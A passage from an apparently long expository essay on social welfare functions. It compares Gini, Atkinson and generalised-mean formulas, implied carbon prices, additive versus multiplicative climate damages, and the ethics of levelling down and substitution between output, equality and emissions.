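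The objection also applies to the plain product, because it concerns more than the overall score. The fire raises the plain equality index from 0.6 to 0.73, so anyone who multiplies by that index because they think equality is good in itself must admit that the fire is good in one respect. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, gives a harsher example, in which half the world is blind and blinding the rest would make everyone equal. Many people find it abominable to call that an improvement in any respect.

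Moderate egalitarians answer that equality is one value among several, and that levelling down always makes an outcome worse overall. Parfit (2012) thought this answer was not enough, because a moral theory can reach the right overall verdicts and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

Temkin replies by attacking a principle behind the objection, which he calls the Slogan. According to the Slogan, one situation can't be worse or better than another in any respect if it isn't worse or better for anyone. The principle is attractive, and he thinks it explains much of economists' attachment to the Pareto principle. But it rules out some common moral beliefs. Many people would find it regrettable if the wicked flourished more than the good, even if nobody would be better off otherwise. If that makes sense, an outcome can be unfair, and in that respect bad, without being bad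 for anyone. Temkin accepts that levelling down is better in one respect. His position is consistent, and whether to adopt it depends on whether one finds it harder to give up the Slogan or to accept that the fire is good in some respect.

Even an egalitarian who agrees with Temkin may want a different index. He regards incomes of 1,000 and 2,000 as more unequal than incomes of 10 and 20, but the Gini coefficient is 1/6 in both cases.

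### Priority for the worse off

People who find the levelling-down objection convincing can turn to what Parfit called the priority view. It gives more weight to a benefit the worse off the recipient is, regardless of how anyone else is doing. As a formula, with income standing in for well-being, it is

W = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x_N)

where g rises with income but more and more slowly. Nothing about levelling down is good on this view. Temkin stresses that it isn't a form of egalitarianism, since it permits vast increases in inequality for the sake of a slight gain to the worst off. He also cites an argument by Ingmar Persson that the priority view is as impersonal as egalitarianism, which would put it in conflict with the spirit of the Slogan too. By Newbery's theorem, no function of this form ranks distributions as income times equality does. Someone who moves from equality to priority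 therefore has to change the formula as well as the justification.

Anthony Atkinson introduced the most widely used version in 1970:

W = Σ xᵢ^(1−ε) ÷ (1 − ε), or Σ log xᵢ when ε = 1

In *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek (2024) explain that when a person's consumption rises by 1 percent, the social value of one more unit of consumption for that person falls by ε percent, where ε is the inequality-aversion parameter. At ε = 0, only total consumption matters, and as ε grows, the ranking comes to depend on the poorest person alone.

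The Atkinson index, A, is the share of total income that a society could give up without loss of welfare if it divided the rest equally. With ε = 1, the equal income that gives the same welfare is the geometric mean. For the five people, this is the fifth root of 10 × 20 × 30 × 40 × 100, or 29.9. Average income is 40, so A = 1 − 29.9/40 = 0.25. Output multiplied by (1 − A) is 150, compared with 120 using the plain Gini index.

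With ε = 1, the choice about Maria and Tom depends only on the product of their incomes. The tax raises that product from 400 to 420, so it is an improvement whatever the other three people earn. The fire raises the equality factor, 1 − A, from 0.75 to 0.87, but lowers output times that factor from 150 to 130. A rising equality factor therefore doesn't prove that a planner values equality for its own sake, because it also rises under this formula, which someone could adopt purely out of concern for the badly off.

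A value of ε must still be chosen. The economist Arthur Okun's thought experiment helps show what different values imply. Someone with 5,000 dollars passes one dollar to someone with 1,000 dollars in a leaky bucket, so only part of it arrives. At ε = 0.5, the transfer is worthwhile if at least 45 cents arrive. The minimum falls to 20 cents at ε = 1 and 4 cents at ε = 2. With Gini weights, the minimum cannot be calculated without knowing how many people earn between 1,000 and 5,000 dollars.

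Del Campo and colleagues collected 435 estimates of ε from 24 studies of actual policies and survey answers. Studies of whole tax systems or income distributions mostly give values between 1 and 2. Values are usually below 1 when an identified group gives to another, especially in foreign aid. There is little support for values above 3. Del Campo and colleagues call it "a heroic assumption" that existing policies reflect what people believe is good, and tax schedules also reflect who holds power. In the five-person economy, an ε of about 1.8 gives the same score as the plain Gini index, so the product falls towards the upper end of the range for tax systems.

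Atkinson's index has a practical weakness that the Gini coefficient lacks. If ε is 1 or more, one person with zero income reduces the whole score to zero. Zero incomes are common in survey data, and a simulated firm that ran out of coins would have the same effect.

### Other weights on rank

One can also keep the ranks and change the weights. A generalised Gini function has the form

W = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Nx_N, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ w_N ≥ 0

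where x₁ is the lowest income. Because the weights never increase with rank, the function satisfies the transfer principle, and because none is negative, levelling down never raises the score. *Evaluating the Impact of Regulatory Policies on Social Welfare in Difference-in-Difference Settings* (2023) lists the utilitarian function and average income times one minus the Gini coefficient as two special cases. It also includes a version for policymakers concerned with the lower tail of the distribution.

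*The Social Welfare Implications of the Zenga Index* (2020) traces the extended Gini to work by Kakwani and by Donaldson and Weymark in 1980. A single parameter sets how steeply the weights fall as income rises. The ordinary coefficient corresponds to recording the lower income in each pair of people, and the next step is to record the lowest in each group of three. With groups of three, the weights for the five people become 2.44, 1.48, 0.76, 0.28 and 0.04, and the score is 92.

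Axioms give little help in choosing between these functions. *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) sets out twelve axioms for measures like the Gini coefficient, but every member of a family of higher-order versions satisfies them, as does any weighted average of those members. *Measure of Morality* (2025) derives two egalitarian rules from axioms, one using the Gini index and the other a generalised Atkinson index.

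Changing the rank weights doesn't remove the dependence on bystanders. Sakamoto studies a wider class, W = Σ wᵢ × g(xᵢ), in which a person's weight depends on rank and g depends on their level of well-being. Equal weights give the priority view, and a linear g gives the generalised Gini. Sakamoto concludes that theories of distributive justice differ only in how strongly they respond to inequality and poverty. That may be true of their formulas, but Parfit and Temkin disagree about whether levelling down is good in any respect, which is not a difference of degree.

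The table compares several of these measures for the five people. The last column shows how many times as much an extra unit counts if it goes to the poorest person rather than the richest.

| Measure | Score | Poorest relative to richest |
|---|---|---|
| Output alone | 200 | 1 |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 173 | 3.2 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 150 | 10 |
| Plain Gini | 120 | 9 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 115 | 100 |
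| Normalised Gini | 100 | no limit |
| Lowest of three | 92 | 61 |

Measures with similar scores can rank policies differently. The plain Gini score (120) and the Atkinson score at ε = 2 (114.5) are within 5 percent of each other. But if a tax took 20 from the richest person and only 1 of it reached the poorest, the Gini score would fall to 117.8, while the Atkinson score would rise to 118.1.

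## How the emissions penalty works and what price it puts on pollution

The five-person example used c = 0.02 for convenience, but every value of c implies a carbon price, which is easier to judge than c itself. This price is the extra output needed to keep welfare unchanged when emissions rise by one unit. Anyone who adopts the welfare function should approve a clean-up only if it costs less than this price per unit of emissions removed.

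### Three forms of penalty

A planner can penalize emissions by subtracting an amount from the score, multiplying the score by a factor that falls linearly with emissions, or multiplying it by the exponential factor. In the table, k is the score lost per unit of emissions, and e_max is the emissions level at which the linear factor reaches zero.

| Form | Formula | Implied carbon price |
|---|---|---|
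| Subtraction | Y × E − k × e | k/E |
| Linear factor | Y × E × (1 − e/e_max) | Y/(e_max − e) |
| Exponential factor | Y × E × exp(−c × e) | c × Y |

These prices hold when all incomes rise or fall in the same proportion, which keeps the equality index constant. With the exponential factor, one more unit of output then raises the score by E × exp(−c × e), and one more unit of emissions lowers it by c × Y × E × exp(−c × e). Dividing the second amount by the first gives a price of c × Y. The same method gives k / E for subtraction and Y / (e_max − e) for the linear factor.

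With output of 200 and c = 0.02, the exponential form gives a price of 4 units of income per unit of emissions. With k = 2 and e_max = 60, the other two forms give the same price and similar scores, but the results of the three forms diverge when the economy changes.

| | Subtraction | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 10 units of excess emissions | 80 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
| Price | 4 | 4 | 4 |
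| Price if every income doubles | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Price if excess emissions rise to 50 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Score if excess emissions rise to 50 | 0 | 16.7 | 36.8 |
| Extra emissions offset by doubling every income | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Extra emissions offset by doubling again | 100 | 12.5 | 35 |

Under subtraction, each doubling of incomes makes up for more pollution than the last. With the exponential factor, each doubling makes up for another 35 units, however polluted the economy already is. Only the linear factor limits how much pollution higher incomes can make up for, so it is the natural choice for someone who thinks no amount of wealth could justify pollution beyond a certain level.

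The linear factor turns negative once emissions pass the maximum, so higher incomes and greater equality then lower the score. At 70 units of excess emissions, doubling every income would take the score from −16.7 to −33.3. The United Nations Development Programme avoids this in its planetary-pressures index by choosing a very high maximum. Its *Technical note. Planetary pressures–adjusted Human Development Index* sets the maximum at 69.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, Qatar's level in 1997, and notes that the choice affects how countries rank.

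### The price depends on who pays

The product weights each person's income differently, so the price of emissions also depends on who pays for the clean-up. With c = 0.02 and the normalised index, one more unit of excess emissions lowers the score as much as reducing the rank-weighted sum of incomes from 100 to 98. The most it is worth charging a person to prevent one unit of emissions is therefore 2 divided by that person's rank weight.

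| Who pays | Price, normalised index | Price, plain index |
|---|---|---|
| Person with 10 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Person with 20 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Person with 30 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Person with 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Person with 100 | no limit | 12 |
| Everyone, the same amount | 2 | 2.4 |
| Everyone, in proportion to income | 4 | 4 |

A planner using the normalised index should therefore reject a clean-up that costs the poorest person 1.1 units for each unit of emissions it prevents. The same planner should be willing to take 60 units from the richest person, leaving him level with the next richest, to prevent even the smallest increase in emissions. No amount of extra income for the richest person can make up for any additional pollution.

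Suppose the richest person's income rises from 100 to 200 and brings 10 more units of excess emissions. Output grows by half, but the score falls from 81.9 to 67.0. If all five incomes had grown by half instead, with the same output and emissions, the score would have risen to 100.5. With the plain index, the richest person's gain would lower the score from 98.2 to 93.8. Without any equality index, output times the emissions penalty would rise from 164 to 201. If a government published only the final score, people could easily conclude that pollution had made the country worse off, when the result depended just as much on who received the new income.

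### What to count as emissions

Excess emissions depend on how many allowances the government issues. In the five-person economy, issuing ten more allowances would raise the score from 81.9 to 100 without changing actual emissions. Wang and colleagues' simulated government learned a policy that combined higher carbon emissions with fewer excess emissions. A penalty on the excess measures compliance with the limit, which makes sense if somebody else has set that limit for good reasons and the planner can't change it.

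A planner could count total emissions instead of emissions per person, but then the penalty would depend on the country's size. If two identical countries merged, the new country would emit twice as much as each did before, and a penalty factor of 0.82 would become 0.67, although nobody had polluted more. Counting emissions per person avoids this problem, but if a country's population and emissions both double, its penalty stays the same even though it puts twice as much carbon into the air.

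Carbon dioxide also accumulates. Golosov, Hassler and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Taxes on Fossil Fuel in General Equilibrium*, use an exponential factor much like the one in the product, but apply it to the stock of carbon in the atmosphere. They multiply output by

exp(−γ × (S − S₀))

where S is the stock, S₀ is its level before industrialisation, and γ sets the damage per unit. In their model about half of each tonne leaves the air within a decade, but more than a third is still there after 300 years. Andrés, Barrutiabengoa and colleagues (2023), in *Social Welfare and the Social Cost of Carbon*, give a stock of 883 gigatonnes of carbon in 2021, up from 581 before industrialisation. With their value of γ, that lowers world output by about 0.7 percent.

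A penalty on yearly emissions is the fairer basis for judging a government's performance, because a country's score recovers as soon as it stops emitting. A penalty on the accumulated stock also lowers a government's score for what earlier governments and other countries emitted, although the stock better describes the state of the world.

It also matters whether the penalty counts emissions from what a country produces or from what it consumes. A country that closes its steelworks and imports steel lowers its emissions at home, but making that steel still causes emissions abroad. According to Andrés and colleagues, the emissions embodied in what Switzerland consumed between 2010 and 2019 were about three times those produced within its borders. For most rich countries the gap is smaller, but consumption emissions are still usually higher, so figures based on production understate the emissions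 from what these countries consume.

### Damages that multiply and damages that subtract

Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, found that the choice between multiplying and subtracting could change the value of preventing climate change almost twentyfold. He worked with utility, meaning how much good a given level of consumption does, and not with output. In his example, utility without warming is −1/C, where C is consumption. This number rises towards zero as C grows, so each additional unit of consumption does less good than the one before. Warming of T degrees can then enter in two ways:

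Multiplying: U = −(1/C) × (1 + γT²)

Subtracting: U = −1/C − γT²

Here γ again sets the severity of the damage. To compare the two forms of damage, Weitzman asked what share of their consumption people would give up to undo the warming. That share is γT²/(1 + γT²) if damages multiply, regardless of how rich people are, and γCT²/(1 + γCT²) if damages subtract, which rises with consumption.

Weitzman set γ so that 2°C of warming is as bad as losing 2 percent of today's consumption, where C = 1. Warming of 4°C is then as bad as losing 7.5 percent, whether damages multiply or subtract. After 150 years of growth at 2 percent a year, people would be about 20 times richer. To undo 4°C of warming, they would still give up 7.5 percent of their consumption if damages multiply, but 62 percent if damages subtract.

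He then asked what people today should give up to spare those later people the 4°C of warming, counting a later person's utility as much as their own. The answer is 0.4 percent of today's consumption if damages multiply and 7.5 percent if they subtract. The utility lost to warming shrinks as people get richer if damages multiply, here by a factor of 20, but not if they subtract.

Weitzman thought it hard to argue from basic principles for either multiplying or subtracting. Multiplying suits a world in which warming mostly raises food prices and demand for air conditioning, while subtracting suits the loss of things money can't easily replace, such as biodiversity and health. In a related paper, *What Is the "Damages Function" for Global Warming* (2010), he derived a utility function from two axioms about risk. Both forms are special cases of that function, so the axioms don't determine which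 one to use.

Rezai, van der Ploeg and Withagen (2014), in *Economic Growth and the Social Cost of Carbon*, reached the opposite result by subtracting damages from output instead of utility. In their model of a growing world economy, this makes the carbon price about half of what it is when damages are multiplicative. A fixed loss of goods matters less as output grows, and additional output can replace it. They add that their result isn't directly comparable with Weitzman's, because growth responds to policy in their model, while he takes it as given.

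Much of the disagreement arises because "subtract" can mean subtracting damages from output or from utility. If every income doubles, the carbon price stays the same when damages are subtracted from output, doubles when they multiply output, and quadruples when they are subtracted from Weitzman's utility. The subtractive form Y × E − k × e behaves like the first case, so someone who chooses it because nature is irreplaceable will get the reverse of what they wanted, a carbon price that doesn't rise with income.

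The three-factor product belongs to the middle group. Taking logarithms doesn't change how it ranks societies, and it gives

log W = log Y + log E − c × e

Multiplying output by an exponential factor is the same as subtracting emissions from the logarithm of income. People have to decide how fast the price of pollution should rise as a society gets richer, and using the product means choosing a price that rises exactly in proportion to income.

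### Counting the same harm twice

Suppose smoke from a power station damages nearby farmers' berry crops. National output already falls by the value of the lost berries, so a penalty for the smoke would count that loss twice. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, use this example to show that harm to other businesses distorts the figures for each industry but not the national total. The power company looks more productive than it is, and the farmers look less productive than they are.

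The same objection applies to the emissions penalty to the extent that warming already lowers the incomes in Y. The problem is especially clear in the carbon-market simulation, where heavy emissions can pollute nearby land and firms that produce on it earn fewer coins. Firms also pay fines for excess emissions out of their coins. Since the government's score counts those coins as output, pollution lowers the score once through the lost coins and again through the exponential factor.

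Fines need a separate correction. Muller and colleagues point out that a firm's payments for pollution permits are already part of its costs, so an environmental account should subtract only the damage that exceeds those payments. If the permit price equalled the damage, no further adjustment would be necessary.

A planner can correct for the overlap by lowering c. Suppose the full harm from 10 units of excess emissions justifies a factor of 0.82, and pollution has already cut everyone's income by 5 percent. The penalty needs to cover only the rest, a factor of 0.86, so c should be about 0.015 instead of 0.02.

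This leaves most of the penalty in place, for good reason. Muller and colleagues observe that most damage from pollution falls on things that national accounts leave out, such as health, visibility and recreation. Carbon dioxide will also harm people who live decades from now, and today's income can't include that harm.

A 2026 study in *Nature* by Marshall Burke and colleagues estimates that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 had done about 180 dollars of damage worldwide by 2020 and will do another 1,840 dollars by 2100, though both figures have wide margins of error. Taking one long-haul flight a year over the past decade leads to about 25,000 dollars of future damage by 2100, according to Nature Asia's summary (2026). The researchers compare such costs to unpaid garbage bills (Stanford University, 2026), but they don't claim that emitters owe these exact sums, since compensation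 is a moral and legal question.

Another argument for counting later harm is consistency. Output includes investment, such as new factories and railways, which is valued mainly for the consumption it will make possible later. A measure that counts these future benefits should also count the future harm from emissions, which on this view are a negative investment.

The argument works for a single year's score. But if a planner adds up scores over many years, and the later incomes already reflect the warming, a penalty for future harm counts that harm twice, once when firms emit and again when incomes fall. Such a planner should limit the penalty to harm that never appears in anyone's income, such as the loss of species.

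### Estimating the price instead of choosing it

Economists have a separate method for pricing carbon. They estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the total harm that one more tonne does from now on, with later harm discounted, meaning that it counts for less the further off it is. The formula of Golosov and colleagues shows what the estimate depends on. Put simply, it is

price = γ × D × Y

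where Y is world output in a year, γ is the share of output lost per unit of carbon in the air, and D is the number of years that a unit spends there, after discounting. This has the same shape as the product's c × Y, with γ × D in place of c. A penalty on yearly emissions can therefore stand in for damage from the stock, provided that c reflects how long carbon stays in the air.

D depends heavily on the discount rate. At 1.5 percent a year, D is about 34 years and the price is 57 dollars per ton of carbon. At 0.1 percent, D is almost 300 years and the price is 500 dollars. The price also depends on how much damage warming does. At a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the price is 25 dollars if the damage is moderate and 489 dollars if it is catastrophic. Estimating the price is less arbitrary than picking c directly, but it still requires an ethical choice about how much future people should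 count.

The formula also relies on simplifying assumptions, including logarithmic utility and a constant saving rate. Rezai and colleagues relaxed some of them and found that the best carbon price was no longer a fixed share of world output.

De Ridder and Rachel (2025), in *Emissions-Adjusted Total Factor Productivity*, apply the social cost of carbon to total factor productivity, which measures how much output an economy gets from a given bundle of labour, capital and other inputs. Their adjusted measure is

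adjusted productivity = productivity × (1 − social cost of carbon × emissions/output)

This factor resembles the linear one, but it reaches zero at a higher emissions level when output is higher. Multiplying output by the term in brackets is the same as subtracting the social cost of emissions from output, so the price of a tonne is the same however rich the country is.

The emissions penalty is calculated using two estimates of the social cost of carbon. The lower one, 252 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, comes from a review of 1,823 estimates in 147 studies. The higher one, about 925 dollars, comes from research in which 1°C of global warming reduces world output by 12 percent. With the higher estimate, American productivity is 25 to 30 percent lower than in the usual statistics. But because American emissions have fallen over the past 20 years, the adjustment also adds 0.4 percentage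 points to annual productivity growth, enough to cancel the slowdown since the mid-2000s. With the lower estimate, it rarely changes annual growth by more than 0.1 points, so the claim that cleaner production has made up for slow growth depends on using the higher one.

Andrés and colleagues subtract the social cost of carbon from consumption and find that this lowers welfare by about 2 percent on average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This figure is probably too high, because they appear to apply a price per tonne of carbon to tonnes of carbon dioxide. The price, about 105 dollars in 2019, comes from the formula of Golosov and colleagues. One tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the loss should be closer to half a percent.

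These estimates can also guide the choice of c. For the United States, the higher social cost corresponds to an exponential factor of 0.74 to 0.78, if e covers all emissions, not only those above an allowance. But the same c would not suit other countries. The implied price is c times a country's own output, so a tonne from an economy ten times as large would cost ten times as much, even though it warms the planet by the same amount. Using emissions per person makes the price proportional to average income instead, which still varies widely. The formula of Golosov and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses world output. A planner who compares countries would have to set a different c for each one to get the same price per tonne everywhere.

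De Ridder and Rachel count the damage emissions cause everywhere in the world, as most policy evaluations do. If they counted only the damage within each country, the penalty would be so small that it would hardly matter in most countries. It might even be negative in colder places such as Canada and the United Kingdom, in which case a government could raise its score by emitting more.

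## What multiplying implies about trading one goal for another

An implied carbon price is an example of what economists call a marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one goal that exactly makes up for a small loss of another. Every formula that combines several goals into one score implies such rates, even if its inventor never thought about them.

Taking logarithms of the three-factor product gives ln W = ln Y + ln E − c × e, and a small change in a logarithm is roughly a percentage change. A 1 percent fall in output therefore lowers ln W by about 0.01, and a 1 percent rise in the equality index raises it by about the same amount. The two changes roughly cancel at any level of output, equality or emissions.

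In units of income, though, the rate of exchange between output and equality varies. Making up for a loss of 0.01 on the equality index takes about 0.01 × Y/E more output. For the five people and the plain index that is 3.3 units, and it would be 6.7 if all their incomes doubled. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in the ratio of two goals that goes with a 1 percent change in their rate of exchange. With the product, the rate of exchange is the ratio Y/E itself, so the elasticity is 1. At an elasticity of 0 neither goal could replace the other, while at an infinite elasticity they would replace each other at a fixed rate, however scarce one of them became.

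### What a Gini point is worth

A Gini point is a change of 0.01 in the Gini coefficient. When the coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.39, the plain equality index rises from 0.60 to 0.61, so a planner using the product should value the change the same as a 1.67 percent increase in output. In a more equal country, where the coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.24, a point is worth 1.33 percent of output. Normalising the index raises the value of a point in small populations. For the five people, the fall from 0.40 to 0.39 raises the normalised index from 0.50 to 0.5125, which is worth 2.5 percent of output.

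The other formulas that Amiel and Cowell examined imply quite different values. The table shows the percentage rise in output that raises welfare as much as a one-point fall in G in a large country.

| Measure | G = 0.25 | G = 0.40 | G = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ/(1 + G), Kakwani | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| log μ − G, Katz | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| μ(1 − G), the product | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| μ(1 − G)/(1 + G), Chipman and Dagum | 2.15 | 2.40 | 3.14 |

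Under the product, a 0.01 reduction in the Gini coefficient is worth a larger percentage of output in a country that is already very unequal. That suits people who think severe inequality is the most urgent kind, but it happens only because 0.01 is a larger share of an equality score of 0.40 than of one of 0.75. With Kakwani's measure, the same reduction is worth less as inequality rises.

These differences could change policy decisions. Dutch taxes and cash benefits lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.40 to 0.31 in 2020. If market incomes would be just as unequal without them, a planner using the product should keep them unless abolishing them would raise output by more than 15 percent. With Kakwani's measure, the threshold is 7 percent. If abolition would raise output by 10 percent, a planner using the product should therefore keep the Dutch system, while one using Kakwani's measure should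 abolish it.

### How much more output can buy back

The score is zero if output or the equality index is zero. Otherwise, more output can make up for any loss of equality. With the plain index, a group of five scores 120 if four people have 1 each and the fifth has 576, which is the same score as the original five. Output has nearly tripled, but the equality index has dropped from 0.60 to 0.21, and four of the five have lost at least 90 percent of their income.

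Normalising the index rules out this exchange, because the richest person's income no longer counts, but it still allows similar ones. If three people have 1 each and two have 191 each, the normalised score is 100, the same as for the original five.

Emissions are even easier to make up for, since under the exponential penalty enough output can offset any amount of them. With c = 0.02, multiplying output by 2.72 offsets 50 more units of excess emissions, and multiplying it by about 22,000 offsets 500. If output grows by 2.02 percent a year and equality stays the same, excess emissions can rise by one unit every year forever without lowering the score.

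### Sums, minimum rules and the formula that connects them

A weighted sum and a minimum rule are the obvious alternatives to a product. All three belong to one family, which economists call constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) functions and statisticians call generalised means:

M = (w₁ × x₁ᵖ + w₂ × x₂ᵖ + w₃ × x₃ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the scores for the three goals, the weights w add up to 1, and p sets how easily one goal can replace another. As da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, explain, the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − p), and the amount of goal 2 that makes up for losing a unit of goal 1 is

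(w₁/w₂) × (x₂/x₁)^(1 − p)

With p = 1, M is a weighted average, and the rate of exchange between goals is constant. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean. With equal weights, the geometric mean is the cube root of the three-factor product, so it ranks societies in the same order as the product does. With p = −1, M is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit, M approaches the lowest of the three scores.

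The next table applies four welfare functions from this family, with equal weights, to three invented societies. It gives output relative to Northland's and uses the plain equality index.

| | Northland | Midland | Southland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Equality index | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Penalty factor | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average (elasticity infinite) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
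| Geometric mean (elasticity 1) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Harmonic mean (elasticity 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Minimum (elasticity 0) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Northland has the best average, because its wealth and low emissions make up for its inequality at a fixed rate. Midland ranks first under the product. Under the minimum rule, Southland ranks first and Northland last. Across the whole family, Northland leads when the elasticity is above about 2, Southland when it is below about 0.16, and Midland in between.

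The case for a minimum rule comes from Liebig's law of the minimum in agriculture, under which the scarcest nutrient limits how much a crop can grow and adding more of the others doesn't help. If output, equality and a stable climate were all necessary in this way, a society would be only as well off as its lowest score. But then improving any other score counts for nothing. Midland could double its output without gaining anything, as long as its equality index stayed at 0.5. Few people would accept that result if Midland were poor.

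The choice of formula may matter less in practice than this table suggests. da Silva Vieira and colleagues ranked ten invented countries by 17 methods, using emissions, material use, life expectancy, education and income. When they replaced the average with the minimum, no country moved by more than two places, and replacing it with the geometric mean changed the order even less. The formula mattered most for countries with very uneven scores. One had nearly the highest income but the worst emissions and material use, the kind of country that people with different views on growth and the environment disagree about most. It came eighth by the average, tied for last by the geometric mean, and sixth by a method that counts only the number of indicators on which one country beats another.

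The tie for last place also depended on which countries were compared. To put the five indicators on a common scale, the researchers scored the worst country on each indicator 0 and the best 1. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so the rich polluter tied with a country that had the cleanest environment and the worst living conditions. If an even dirtier country had been included, the rich polluter's environmental scores would have risen above zero without any change in the country itself.

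### Rankings that don't depend on units

The best argument for multiplying is that it avoids arbitrary results when goals are measured in different units. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* gives an example from the Netherlands. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The average fell from 258 to 255, as if pollution had decreased. But a kiloton of phosphorus does about as much harm as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so one could also write the phosphorus figures as 3,060 and 3,100 kilotons of nitrogen. The average then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean, which multiplies the figures instead of adding them, falls in both cases.

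Ebert and Welsch (2004) showed in *Meaningful environmental indices* that when an index is continuous and rises with every quantity, its rankings are independent of the units only if they match those of a product of powers, such as X₁ᵃ × X₂ᵇ. This result applies when each quantity has a natural zero, as incomes and weights do, and people can choose the unit of each one separately.

Changing a unit multiplies a quantity by a constant, which adds a constant to its logarithm. For a ranking to stay the same under all such shifts, one logarithm must trade for another at the same rate everywhere. The ranking must therefore follow a weighted sum of the logarithms, which is the logarithm of a product of powers of the quantities.

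The three invented societies show the same thing. Quadrupling the output target lowers their output scores to 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. Midland then has the best average, and the minimum rule reverses its earlier ranking, putting Northland first and Southland last. The three-factor product falls to a quarter of its previous value for every society, so its ranking doesn't change.

This is a good argument against adding up numbers with equal weights for lack of a better idea, but a weaker one against a planner who has thought about the weights. Someone who decides that a tonne of emissions is as bad as losing 4 dollars will count a kilogram as 0.4 cents, and the sum will rank societies the same way whichever unit is used. Welsch accepts this, and separately treats cases in which known relationships fix the weights.

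The argument also fits the three-factor product less well than it seems. Output has a natural zero and an arbitrary unit, as the theorem requires. But Y × E² is as independent of units as Y × E, so the theorem gives no reason to leave out the exponent. The equality index has no unit, and its plain and normalised versions differ by more than a constant factor. The original five people score 120 with the plain index and 100 with the normalised one. If each had 22, they would score 110 with either, so the choice of index changes which distribution ranks higher.

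Emissions fit the theorem least, because they appear in an exponent instead of being raised to a power. If a government switches from tonnes to kilograms, it must divide c by 1,000 to keep the ranking the same, just as a planner who adds dollars and tonnes must change the weights. A true product of powers would divide the score by emissions, and would be undefined whenever firms stayed within their allowances.

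Welsch also notes that a product of this kind always has an elasticity of substitution of 1, and a policymaker may think the goals are harder to substitute than that. He still considers the geometric mean more prudent than the arithmetic mean, which has an infinite elasticity.

### Bargaining and independence

Another argument for products comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, in which two people negotiate and each has something to fall back on if the talks fail. Nash proved that the only solution meeting four conditions is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. The agreement must leave no way to make both people better off, treat people in identical positions alike, stay the same when a rejected option disappears, and not depend on the unit or zero point of either person's utility.

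Nash's bargaining conditions make sense for people, but output and equality are goals, and his theory doesn't require a planner to treat them alike. The ministers for finance, welfare and the environment could bargain for output, equality and lower emissions, but giving all three the same influence would be a political choice.

If we apply Nash's product to the five people themselves, with income as utility and zero income for everyone if they fail to agree, it equals their five incomes multiplied together. Maximising it therefore implies measuring inequality with Atkinson's index at ε = 1 rather than with the Gini coefficient.

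Suppose that how much output someone would give up for more equality never depends on emissions, and likewise for the other pairs of goals. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) shows that, under some technical conditions, the score can then be written as a sum of separate terms, one for each goal. The logarithm of the three-factor product has this form, but so does √Y + E − e², which implies different rates of exchange. The independence condition therefore supports giving each goal its own term but doesn't determine what the terms should be.

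Multiplying the three terms makes the rate of exchange between output and equality independent of emissions, which is doubtful. If smoke mainly harms people who can't afford to move away or buy air filters, income equality matters more in a polluted city than in a clean one, so the rate should depend on emissions.

Keeney and Raiffa also studied gambles, and there they did find formulas that multiply. For two goals, suppose a person's attitude to gambles on either one doesn't depend on the level of the other. Their utility then has the form

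u = k₁ × u₁ + k₂ × u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂) × u₁ × u₂

where u₁ and u₂ run from 0 for the worst level of each goal to 1 for the best. The number k₁ is the utility of having the best level of the first goal and the worst of the second. Only if k₁ and k₂ are both zero does the formula become a pure product. Someone who uses a pure product must therefore believe that the highest possible output with the worst possible equality is no better than the worst of both. That is defensible if the worst equality means that one person has everything and the rest starve, but not if it means a Gini coefficient of 0.6.

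Wang and colleagues trained their simulated government to maximise the expected value of rewards that come from the product, so how the product ranks gambles matters in practice. Suppose one policy gives an equal chance of an output of 200 with an equality index of 0.8, or an output of 100 with an index of 0.4. Another gives an equal chance of 200 with 0.4, or 100 with 0.8. The expected scores are 100 and 80, so the government should choose the first policy and risk doing badly on both goals at once. If its reward were the logarithm of the product, the government would be indifferent between the two policies, even though the logarithm ranks certain outcomes in the same way as the product.

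Seth (2009), in *A Class of Association Sensitive Multidimensional Welfare Indices*, starts from more general conditions. One is that doubling everyone's achievements in every respect doubles welfare. Another is that welfare rises when one group becomes better off and the rest of society doesn't change. These and a few other conditions lead to generalised means, but the exponent p can be any number, so the product is again one option among many.

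Seth combines the goals for each person before combining people, so his indices reflect whether the same people do badly on several goals. Suppose two people have incomes of 1 and 4, and the air scores 1 where one of them lives and 4 where the other lives. If we take the geometric mean of each person's income and air score, and then the harmonic mean across the two people, welfare is 1.6 when the poorer person breathes the dirtier air and 2 when the richer person does. A product of society-wide totals and indices is the same in both cases.

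### Weak and strong sustainability

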